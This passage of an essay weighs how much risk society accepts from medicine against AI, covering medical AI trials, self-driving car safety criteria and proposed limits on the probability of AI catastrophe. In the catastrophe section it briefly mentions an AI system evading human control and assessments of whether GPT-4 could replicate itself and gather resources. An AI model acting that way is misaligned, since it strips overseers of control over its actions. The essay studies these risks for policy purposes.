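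There are good reasons to allow some of this difference. A patient who has an operation runs the risk for her own benefit and has agreed to it. A family near a nuclear plant may benefit no more than anyone else who uses its electricity, and may never have agreed to live beside it. Koessler and colleagues list consent among an organisation's possible grounds for accepting a risk. ONR's threshold for unacceptable risk is also ten times higher for workers, who at least chose the job, than for the public.

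Consent and benefit alone don't justify medicine's higher risk, because airline passengers also choose to fly and benefit from the flight. The important difference is that a patient is already in danger, and refusing to treat her may kill her. Suppose a disease kills half of the people who have it, and an operation cures it but kills 2 in 100. A hospital that refused to do anything riskier than 1 in 10,000 would turn all of these patients away, and 48 more in every 100 would die. An airline that cancels a flight in bad weather usually delays its passengers by a day. This reason for accepting more risk is much weaker for a hip replacement that could wait until the hospital has enough staff, and it does not apply to a healthy person who comes in for a screening test.

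Medical care as a whole may also do enough good to outweigh its mistakes. If each of the 251,454 people in the highest estimate lost ten years of life, the average American would lose about 2.7 days a year, or seven months over a lifetime of 79 years. On the lowest estimate, the lifetime loss would be about 19 days. Better food, clean water and less smoking have also lengthened lives, so the effect of medicine is hard to isolate. Still, antibiotics, insulin, emergency surgery and other treatments together seem very likely to add more than seven months to the average life. That is a strong reason to have hospitals, but patients would gain even more if hospitals made fewer mistakes.

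None of these reasons justifies accepting a death from the wrong drug. Suppose that of the two patients in 100 who die after the operation, one bleeds to death although the surgeon did everything properly, and the other dies because a nurse injected the wrong drug. Surgeons can't cure the other patients without risking deaths like the first, but the operation would have worked just as well without the nurse's mistake. The patient's illness doesn't excuse the mistake either, because a weak patient is easier to kill and needs more care.

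Patients' consent doesn't do much to justify the risk of medical error. A surgical patient agrees to risks the surgeon can describe, such as bleeding, but nobody asks her to agree to being given the wrong drug. Going to a hospital doesn't mean she accepts its mistakes, even if she knows they happen, because a patient with a burst appendix has no error-free hospital to go to instead. Her own hospital probably couldn't tell her how often it makes mistakes, because American hospitals miss about half the harm they cause.

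The death rates at the start of this comparison count only deaths that someone considered preventable. The reasons for allowing medicine more risk mostly apply to other deaths, such as those from unavoidable drug reactions, so they cannot justify 1 preventable death in 1,500 admissions, or 1 in 340.

A better defence of accepting some preventable deaths is that preventing them would take too much time and money from other care. If two nurses check every dose, they have less time to turn patients or notice that someone is getting worse. Money spent on one precaution may come out of another patient's treatment, so a rule that made hospitals spend ten times what a precaution was worth could cause more deaths than it prevented. Hospitals therefore have a case for weighing costs and benefits more evenly than a nuclear operator must. They would still have to identify what more they could do and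 justify not doing it. Amalberti and colleagues list exhausted staff, routine overtime, overloaded schedules and chronic shortages as obvious sources of error that health care had done little to reduce.

Training is a harder case. Amalberti and colleagues cite a study of US veterans' hospitals in which surgery was riskier at teaching hospitals, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. An experienced surgeon might have avoided some of the beginners' mistakes, but surgeons become experienced only by operating as beginners. The training benefits later patients, not those injured in the process. Closer supervision can reduce the extra risk, and a patient could reasonably ask who will be operating.

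## The argument for holding AI to medicine's standard

Few people expect an AI system to fail only once in a billion hours, as an airliner's critical equipment must. Medicine can look like a more realistic standard, because doctors also use things they cannot fully explain and sometimes harm patients with them. The case for applying it to AI needs something like these steps:

1. Medicine uses treatments that nobody fully understands, and medical care causes substantial harm.
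2. Society is right to accept this, because researchers have measured the benefits and found them larger.
3. Researchers can measure and weigh AI's harms and benefits in the same way.
4. Therefore, AI is acceptable when its harms and benefits are comparable to medicine's.

The argument is most plausible for harms that affect people one at a time, such as a missed cancer or a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Researchers can count these harms and compare them with those caused by doctors and human drivers. The argument faces further problems when an AI failure could kill many people at once.

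Medicine uses treatments it can't explain and causes a great deal of harm, but most of the harm doesn't come from the lack of explanation. Nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood, but that uncertainty has nothing to do with why nurses sometimes inject the wrong drug. Harm from an opaque AI system would be more like a drug reaction than like most hospital errors.

### What defenders of the comparison conclude

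London wrote mainly about AI systems that make diagnoses or predictions, for example from images of the retina. He argues that in medicine a trial is often more reliable than an explanation. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials later showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer and dying more often than those who did not, so researchers stopped the trial early.

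Doctors often cannot explain their own judgements either, such as how a patient's age or other illnesses should change the treatment. If an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than an explainable one, some patients will suffer in hospitals that choose the explainable one. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

But London does not think that accuracy on one task makes a system fit for others. He discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated those with asthma as less likely to die than the others. This was correct, because hospitals usually send asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saves many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could do without intensive care would put asthma patients in danger. London therefore wants regulators to limit each system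 to tasks researchers have tested it on. He also wants researchers to compare each system with standard care before clinics adopt it, in trials that measure results important to patients, and to keep checking it afterwards.

In *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, an op-ed for the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2017) also compares AI to medicine. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, nearly a century before anyone discovered viruses, and doctors still prescribe some antidepressants without knowing how they work. Scherer concludes that companies should test an AI system rigorously before selling it, at least if its designers cannot follow its reasoning. He doubts that an agency like the FDA would be practical for AI, and expects courts to demand the testing instead. He also warns that expensive tests would favour the largest technology companies, as they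 have favoured large drug companies.

Scherer is too confident about drug trials, though. He writes that trials would very likely expose any hidden dangers, but doctors were already prescribing the drugs for irregular heart rhythms when a trial revealed how dangerous they were.

Mishra's Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, argues that doctors could provide an acceptable standard of care with AI systems that nobody can interpret. Mishra answers three objections: that doctors cannot tell when to rely on such a system, that patients cannot share in a decision without knowing the reasons for it, and that nobody would be accountable. Mishra acknowledges that other objections remain.

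These writers argue that good testing can make an explanation unnecessary. None of them makes the much stronger claim that AI may do as much harm as medicine. Medicine is also less permissive than examples such as aspirin and lithium suggest, because these are among the treatments that lasted. According to London, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there.

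### Harm that nobody accepted

Society has accepted some medical harms, such as the brain infections from natalizumab, in exchange for larger benefits, but hospital errors continue without any such decision. An AI company cannot cite those errors as a level of harm that society has agreed to, just as an airline could not excuse a crash by citing road deaths.

Apart from errors, the harm comes mostly from drug reactions and the complications of proper treatment. Another industry could not claim the total as its own allowance, because the FDA weighs each drug separately. Even if medicines kill around 20,000 American hospital patients a year without any mistake by staff, that would not justify letting a chatbot kill 20,000 people, or even one. Whether any deaths were acceptable would depend on how much good the chatbot did for the people it put at risk.

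Doctors' errors are still a useful baseline. Suppose the doctors at a clinic miss 10 of every 100 heart attacks, and would miss only 6 with help from an AI system. Missing 6 is better, even if missing 10 was never acceptable. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that because human error already harms many patients and specialists are often hard to reach, anyone worried about harm from medical AI should compare it with the harm patients face without it.

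This argument applies only where AI replaces or helps the people who make the errors. It does not justify an AI system that wrongly accuses someone of fraud, because that system does not prevent doctors' mistakes.

### Whether AI's harms can be measured like a drug's

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, describes several practices that drug companies follow and AI companies mostly do not. A drug company tests its product on a defined group of patients for a defined purpose, and may market it only to patients for whom it has good evidence. If it modifies the drug, it needs new studies. AI companies release their models for customers and settings very different from those they tested. Doctors can prescribe drugs off-label, so the contrast is less sharp than Schons suggests, but drug companies cannot promote those uses.

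Before a drug trial, researchers also decide how common a harm would have to be to matter, then recruit enough patients to detect it. Schons writes that AI companies typically ask three to ten experts to try to make a model do something dangerous. If the experts fail, thousands of other users may still succeed. Limited testing can miss ordinary mistakes too. By the rule of three, 3,000 test conversations without any dangerous advice would show only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Ten million such conversations a year could still include up to 10,000 with dangerous advice.

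Outsiders check drug companies' work at many stages. Ethics committees approve each trial, independent boards watch the results for signs of harm, and public registries list the trials. During a trial, researchers record every medical problem a patient has, whether or not they think the drug caused it. Schons lists most such checks, including the reporting of injuries after release, as not yet standard for AI. The comparison seems to date from about 2024, so AI companies may have adopted some of them since.

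Schons also estimates that safety and quality account for 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug, but only a few percent of the cost of an AI model. The gap is probably real, but the figures exaggerate it. The drug figure includes the cost of failed drugs and of trials that test whether a drug works, while the AI figure relies partly on unnamed industry insiders.

AI companies could close most of these gaps. A company could choose one use, run a trial, and publish the injuries. This would be hardest for a general-purpose chatbot, which has thousands of uses. Schons thinks companies should narrow what such models are for until they can test them properly. That would improve the evidence but remove much of the reason people want a general-purpose model.

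It is also hard to work out which injuries an AI system caused. De Kok argues in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm* that medical injuries usually result from one identifiable person's act, while injuries from AI may result from a combination of the data, the design and the hospital's practices. One example is an algorithm from the company Optum that was meant to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra preventive care. It relied on how much patients' care had cost, and overlooked more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified. A patient it overlooked would have had no way to know, and a reviewer reading that patient's record would probably have seen nothing wrong.

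But plenty of medical harm is just as hard to trace. Researchers had to compare groups of patients to establish the danger of rofecoxib, and they discovered the problem with Optum's algorithm the same way. Anyone with access to the data can measure this kind of harm by making such a comparison, which is a good reason to require one.

### What tests of medical AI have found

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM, a benchmark that measures how often AI advice could harm patients. Its 100 cases come from doctors' real requests for a specialist's advice, with details altered to protect the patients. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic. A model could err by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed that it was.

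The researchers' main analysis covered 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases. The clinical tools did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Every model did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

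The highest figure does not mean that the worst system would seriously injure a quarter of patients. The strict grading often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might have arranged anyway. But doctors in a hurry may assume that a good answer is complete.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every system did better than that. But a patient whose doctor has already asked for a specialist's opinion would not normally go without care, so doing nothing is too low a standard.

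Patients who consult a chatbot themselves may have nobody to catch its mistakes. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians found 5 to 13 percent of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. It also cites research in which AI models used as judges hardly agreed on absolute scores, so a company cannot simply use one model to certify another. Wu and colleagues' automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but its task was easier because it only had to match each answer to actions that physicians had already rated.

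A benchmark cannot show what happens when clinicians use AI with patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied this at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. AI Consult, an assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow light for a moderate concern, and a red light that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits.

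Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, they found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 49 percent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57 percent of visits without it. Treatment errors included failures to advise patients or plan follow-up as well as wrong drugs. Eight days after their visits, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had reached fewer than 40 percent of the patients.

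The evidence of fewer errors also has weaknesses. When two physicians reviewed the same record, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only slightly more often than they would have by chance. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis. The reviewers saw only the records, which the tool was partly meant to improve, so some of the difference may come from better writing rather than better care.

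A study in Nigeria suggests this is a serious concern. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined patients at two clinics in Kano and drafted a plan for each one, then revised it after reading comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. The study included 660 visits, but the researchers used only 491 for these comparisons because an error had revealed the order of the plans in the earlier visits.

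The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. University physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans made with AI, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. With the AI's help, the workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria and more for urinary infections and anaemia, and did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three.

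The workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, so they did not do much to filter out bad advice. The physicians may sometimes have been wrong, but the laboratory results also suggest that the better notes did not lead to better care.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and larger test of how Penda's assistant affects patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer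 failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The difference was still not significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

| Study | Size | Judged from records | Judged from patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | 39,849 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference in how many felt better |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | 660 visits | Reviewers preferred plans made with AI | Physicians who saw the patients found little or no improvement |
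| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | 9,691 patients | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant difference in treatment failure |

Better records, like better laboratory results, benefit patients only if they lead to better health, and so far nobody has shown that they do. This could change with better models, and OpenAI had stronger ones than GPT-4o soon after Korom and colleagues' study began. The Kenyan trial could also have missed a modest benefit, because few patients in either group did badly.

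The trial also leaves rare harms uncertain. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had triggered a red light and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Thirty-three patients died or went into hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers did not blame the tool for any of these cases. By the rule of three, finding no serious injuries from the tool among 4,693 patients is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,600, or 250 a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, though the true number may well be zero. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their summary but warn that the trial was too small to show this for rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

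### Whether beating the average clinician is enough

Whether an AI is "better than a doctor" should be judged against the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be a specialist in a city or nobody in a village. In Kano, the health workers said they would normally have referred 77 percent of the patients to a physician, so an assistant that improved the workers' plans might still give worse advice than the physician would have.

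An average improvement can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose doctors miss 10 of every 100 cancers and an AI system misses 8, but the doctors would have caught 5 of those 8. Replacing the doctors with the AI would spare 7 patients a missed diagnosis but cause 5 others to have one.

In this example, doctors and AI together could miss as few as three cancers, because each would catch most of what the other missed. If a hospital can use both, it should not be satisfied with an AI system that is slightly better than a doctor alone. Wu and colleagues found signs that combining the two helps when they gave cases from their benchmark to 101 American physicians. The physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had made. If they had included everything it suggested, they would have scored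 higher than the AI alone and higher than they actually did.

This benefit is hard to get in practice. The American physicians ignored good advice, and the Nigerian health workers could barely tell it from bad advice. In Kenya, Penda coached its clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red light fell from more than a third to a fifth. A hospital that tests a system with this much support, then installs it without any, may not get the results it got in the trial.

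### Who bears the harm

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, makes the best case that the total number of deaths is not enough to judge whether a machine is safe enough. He has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. He imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the United States and reduce road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 are children on marked crossings in school zones, killed by speeding cars that ran red lights. He doubts the public would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths a year.

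In a less extreme example, no passengers in self-driving taxis would die, but three times as many pedestrians would die as before. About 7,500 American pedestrians died in 2022, so the new total would be around 22,500, still far below 40,000. People who could afford the taxis would be much safer, while people who had to walk would be in more danger.

Koopman is mostly predicting how the public would react. The public can be wrong, but there is a good reason for this reaction, since the pedestrians did not choose the extra risk and get little in return for it. A drug's harms fall mainly on the people who take it, while a self-driving car can kill someone who has never used one.

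The withdrawal of RotaShield suggests that medicine considers who is harmed as well as the total harm and benefit. Someone who wants AI held to medicine's standard should therefore also ask whether a system harms people who would have been unharmed without it. Optum's algorithm could have improved care on average and still been unacceptable because of which patients it overlooked.

Koopman would require a self-driving car to meet several conditions, and a good result on one could not make up for failing another. The car should do no more harm overall than comparable cars with human drivers, and should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. It should be as good as a competent professional driver at avoiding crashes, including those that would be someone else's fault. It should obey traffic laws unless it has a good reason not to, and have no known defect that would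 justify a recall. Once a car meets all these conditions, regulators should not hold it back because it is imperfect.

The rule about identifiable groups is hard to defend in some cases. In the example of the schoolchildren, following it would keep the old cars on the road and let 30,000 more people die each year. Koopman replies that companies should begin with cars that meet the other conditions, even if they save fewer lives at first, and then improve them. This makes sense if engineers can fix the problem, and most would surely try to teach a car to stop at red lights. If they could not, refusing the cars would be much harder to justify.

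He also points out that a machine can be no worse than some licensed drivers and still make the roads more dangerous. Society lets 18-year-olds drive partly because they are a small share of drivers and soon get better. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, there would be more crashes, with no older drivers to compensate for the mistakes. The same defence applies to trainee surgeons, but an AI company could use it only if its system improved with use.

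The public seems to want a strict standard. Koopman cites a survey from early 2025 in which most people feared for their safety with self-driving cars. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, more like the oversight of medicines than self-regulation by the industry. Neither finding shows how much safer than a person a machine would have to be. Some of the fear may also come from unfamiliarity, which would be a poor reason to reject a machine that saved lives.

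### Whether a stricter standard costs lives

Some supporters of self-driving cars say that anyone who delays the cars is in effect killing people. The argument is like London's about accurate diagnostic systems. Suppose a fleet would reduce American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 36,000. If regulators waited two years for a fleet that also met Koopman's other conditions, 8,000 people the first fleet could have saved would die. Those people matter as much as anyone a self-driving car might kill, even though nobody could identify them.

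But this calculation assumes that regulators know how the fleet will affect deaths. If the fleet increased deaths by 10 percent instead, the same two-year delay would save 8,000 lives. Koopman writes that no company has driven enough miles to support a credible conclusion about deaths, and that a software update can change how safe a car is. Comparisons with the average driver can also mislead, because that average includes drunk drivers, bad weather and 20-year-old cars, so a new taxi driving slowly on good roads should have fewer crashes.

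The harm caused by waiting also depends on how regulators use the time. Penda tested its assistant by giving it to half its clinicians and running it silently in the background for the rest, so many patients could benefit while researchers found out whether it worked. Cities can similarly admit a small number of self-driving cars. Consent is harder to get for a trial of cars, because pedestrians, unlike patients, usually cannot decline to take part.

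## Whether the tolerance extends to AI catastrophe

Penda could test its assistant on half of its clinicians because bad advice harms one patient at a time. Some AI researchers also fear failures that could kill much of the population at once. Koessler and colleagues give the examples of terrorists using an AI system to acquire a biological weapon and, more speculatively, a system evading human control. Applying medicine's standard to these risks means comparing yearly deaths with a catastrophe that may never happen.

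### Medicine's toll as a chance of catastrophe

One way to compare an AI catastrophe with preventable hospital deaths is by expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States. At a yearly probability of about 1 in 15,000, its expected deaths would match Rodwin and colleagues' estimate of 22,165 preventable hospital deaths a year. At about 1 in 1,350, they would match Makary and Daniel's estimate of 251,454. If the yearly probability is *p*, the probability of a catastrophe within 50 years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50.

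| Medical deaths to match | Deaths a year | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients killed by medicines without any mistake by staff | About 20,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 0.3% |
| Rodwin and colleagues | 22,165 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.3% |
| Institute of Medicine, upper figure | 98,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 1.4% |
| Makary and Daniel | 251,454 | 1 in 1,350 | 3.6% |

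Only the first row comes close to harm that regulators have accepted. The other rows count preventable deaths, which nobody approved.

The conversion also treats every death as an equal loss, although many patients who die from medical care are old or very ill. If each of them loses ten years of life, and the average person killed in a catastrophe would lose 40, the annual chance of catastrophe that matches 22,165 medical deaths falls to about 1 in 60,000.

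The risk from advanced AI might exceed even the limit in the most generous row. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent, above the 3.6 percent in the last row and about 15 times the 0.3 percent in the first two. The comparison is loose because the question did not specify 50 years and included outcomes in which people survive. Still, someone who accepts both the conversion and the researchers' median would have to conclude that AI is already too dangerous by medicine's standard, at least before counting its benefits.

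### The case for treating the risks alike

If the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 15,000, an average American is as likely to die in it as from a preventable hospital error. She has no obvious reason to mind one death more than the other. A government that spends ten times as much to prevent an expected death from AI as to prevent one in hospital could save more people by moving some of the money to hospital safety. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies could divide their safety spending more consistently if they measured the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit.

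Delaying superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, may also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day worldwide, and a superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore rejects comparing its development to Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill her, but without it she will probably die within months, and if it succeeds she will gain many healthy years.

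Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If launching the system kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch still lengthens the average life as long as

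(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent.

The 97 percent also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer, the best delay in his models is usually less than ten years. In many of them, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, because researchers can learn more once they have the actual system to study.

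These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. In them, everyone has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year of waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people are still too young to be at much risk. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, waiting a year would reduce expected deaths if it lowered the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

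In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and writes that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. A preface to the online version also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### Operating on everyone at once

The best medical argument for accepting a high risk is that the patient is already in danger. This applies well to someone with a terminal illness, who might reasonably want superintelligence as soon as possible, but a healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer version. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict between the old or sick and the young and healthy. A surgeon can operate on one patient now and another later, but an AI developer can't time the risk separately for each person, because a catastrophe would kill people whether or not they wanted to take the risk.

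It is also unclear how everyone could consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) points out that no project that affects many people could go ahead if everyone had a veto. But if some people can't refuse, they have not given informed consent in the medical sense. He concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead, from elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

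*Full speed ahead!*, Häggström's reply to Bostrom, asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Häggström guesses, plausibly, that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. Governments set much stricter limits on the risks they impose on people who object, such as a nuclear plant's neighbours, than on the risks a patient may accept for herself. A majority vote for AI would still impose the risk on people who object, so it would justify a similarly small risk at most.

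Bostrom's formula also implies that people should accept a treatment that is certain to kill 97 percent of them and would let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Hardly anyone would agree to such a treatment, which suggests that the average length of life is not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

A catastrophe would also leave nobody to correct the mistake. In medicine, by contrast, the CDC recommended suspending RotaShield after 15 reports of bowel obstruction, and a family can sue a hospital over a relative's death. Over 50 years, 22,165 deaths a year would add up to about 1.1 million, but Americans could decide in any of those years to spend more on preventing them. An AI risk with about the same expected number of deaths would probably kill nobody in that time, but it would carry a 0.3 percent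 chance of killing all 340 million Americans. A country could reasonably prefer the steady losses because they are limited and it can reduce them as it learns.

This objection is weaker for smaller disasters, which leave survivors who can change the rules. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate AI.

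Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He also cites an older, supposedly conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people may live on Earth in the future. If their lives count as much as those of people alive today, the expected loss rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. A 1-in-450-billion yearly chance of extinction would then match 22,165 deaths.

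Häggström thinks the danger to people now alive is reason enough to act, and he does not rely on this calculation. Decision theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and some people reject counting hypothetical lives. The number of future people is also too uncertain to determine a precise limit. But anyone who gives future generations some weight should want a stricter limit on extinction risk than one based only on the expected deaths of living people.

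### What AI developers accept now

An AI company accepts some risk whenever it releases a powerful model, even if it never says how much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that makes a malicious person 0.01 percent more likely to succeed in acquiring a biological weapon. They found that AI companies had not set risk thresholds, which would limit the likelihood and severity of such harm. The companies instead used capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards or stop if a model has a specified ability, such as helping a person make a biological weapon.

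At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Capabilities are much easier to test, but the tests don't measure how many people would want to misuse a model or how well the rest of society could defend itself.

Koessler and colleagues propose setting limits on both risk and capabilities. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could lead to harm. It would use this to estimate which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. Setting the risk limit in advance would make it harder for a company to call a risk acceptable just because its new model is ready to sell.

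Companies had not generally adopted this approach by 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies still mostly use capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but not how likely it is. Some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop, and others as a signal to add particular safeguards. They often leave no safety margin for mistakes in the tests. There is also no agreed way to combine several risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, into a judgement about the whole model.

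Many companies measure only the risk a new model adds, and they use different baselines, including competitors' models. Suppose each of 20 releases adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. Each addition may look negligible, but together they come to about 1 in 500. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could grow this way without anyone noticing.

Developers and regulators often describe risks in words. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a company to rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or to give a range of percentages. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources without human help, and that more research was needed. Häggström compares this statement with a report for the Manhattan Project on whether an atomic explosion could ignite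 the atmosphere. The physicists thought this very unlikely but wrote that more work was highly desirable, and the project went on to test the bomb.

The FDA also judges drugs without a general limit on how many deaths they may cause. But its reviewers can usually see how many patients a drug helped or harmed in trials, and they do not work for the company that wants to sell it. An AI company that rates its own model's risk of causing a catastrophe has no comparable trial results and is not independent.

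Some of the risk may continue because no company thinks it can stop alone. According to Fortune (2026), Russell says the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but expect that if they do, competitors will overtake them and investors will remove them. If so, the risk has something in common with harm that medicine tolerates by default. The executives are still more responsible for it than most hospital managers are for medical errors, because they know about the danger and choose to build the systems.

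### Proposed limits

Russell has proposed limits far stricter than any derived from medicine. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he treats a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown as acceptable and argues that extinction must be less likely still, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch also reports an upper limit of 1 in 100 million for extinction and compares it to the risk from an asteroid, but gives the acceptable chance of a meltdown as 1 in a million.

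Russell's proposed limit mostly reflects the view that extinction should be at least ten times less likely than a meltdown. He does not seem to have calculated it from expected deaths. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a 1 in 10 million chance per year would mean one expected death every thousand years. A 1 in 100 million chance of extinction would mean 80 a year. By this measure, his limit is much more lenient than the nuclear one, though it is still over 6,000 times stricter than 1 in 15,000.

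In the interview, Russell also says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This would be correct if the risk of extinction were now about 1 in 1,000 a year. The article gives higher estimates from the heads of AI companies, including 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google, but these are for catastrophic harm to humanity and have no stated time period. A 10 percent chance spread over a century would be roughly 1 in 1,000 a year.

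The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a much higher limit. Häggström reports that Aaronson would not stop AI development over a risk of extinction below 2 percent, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. This is a personal judgement about AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because 35 releases with a 2 percent risk each would be slightly more likely than not to end in extinction.

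| Proposal | Highest acceptable risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, apparently per year | Should be rarer than a nuclear meltdown |
| Match to 22,165 hospital deaths | 1 in 15,000 per year | Equal expected deaths |
| Aaronson, in Häggström | 2% in total | Personal judgement that AI may prevent other disasters |
| Bostrom's simplest model | 97% in total | Longer average life for people now alive, compared with never launching |

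Regulators could also copy a limit from another industry, but they would have to choose which one. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators accept a yearly chance of 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators require 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter.

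A third approach is to weigh the deaths against the benefits. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied that ratio to shipping. This would be difficult to do for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue.

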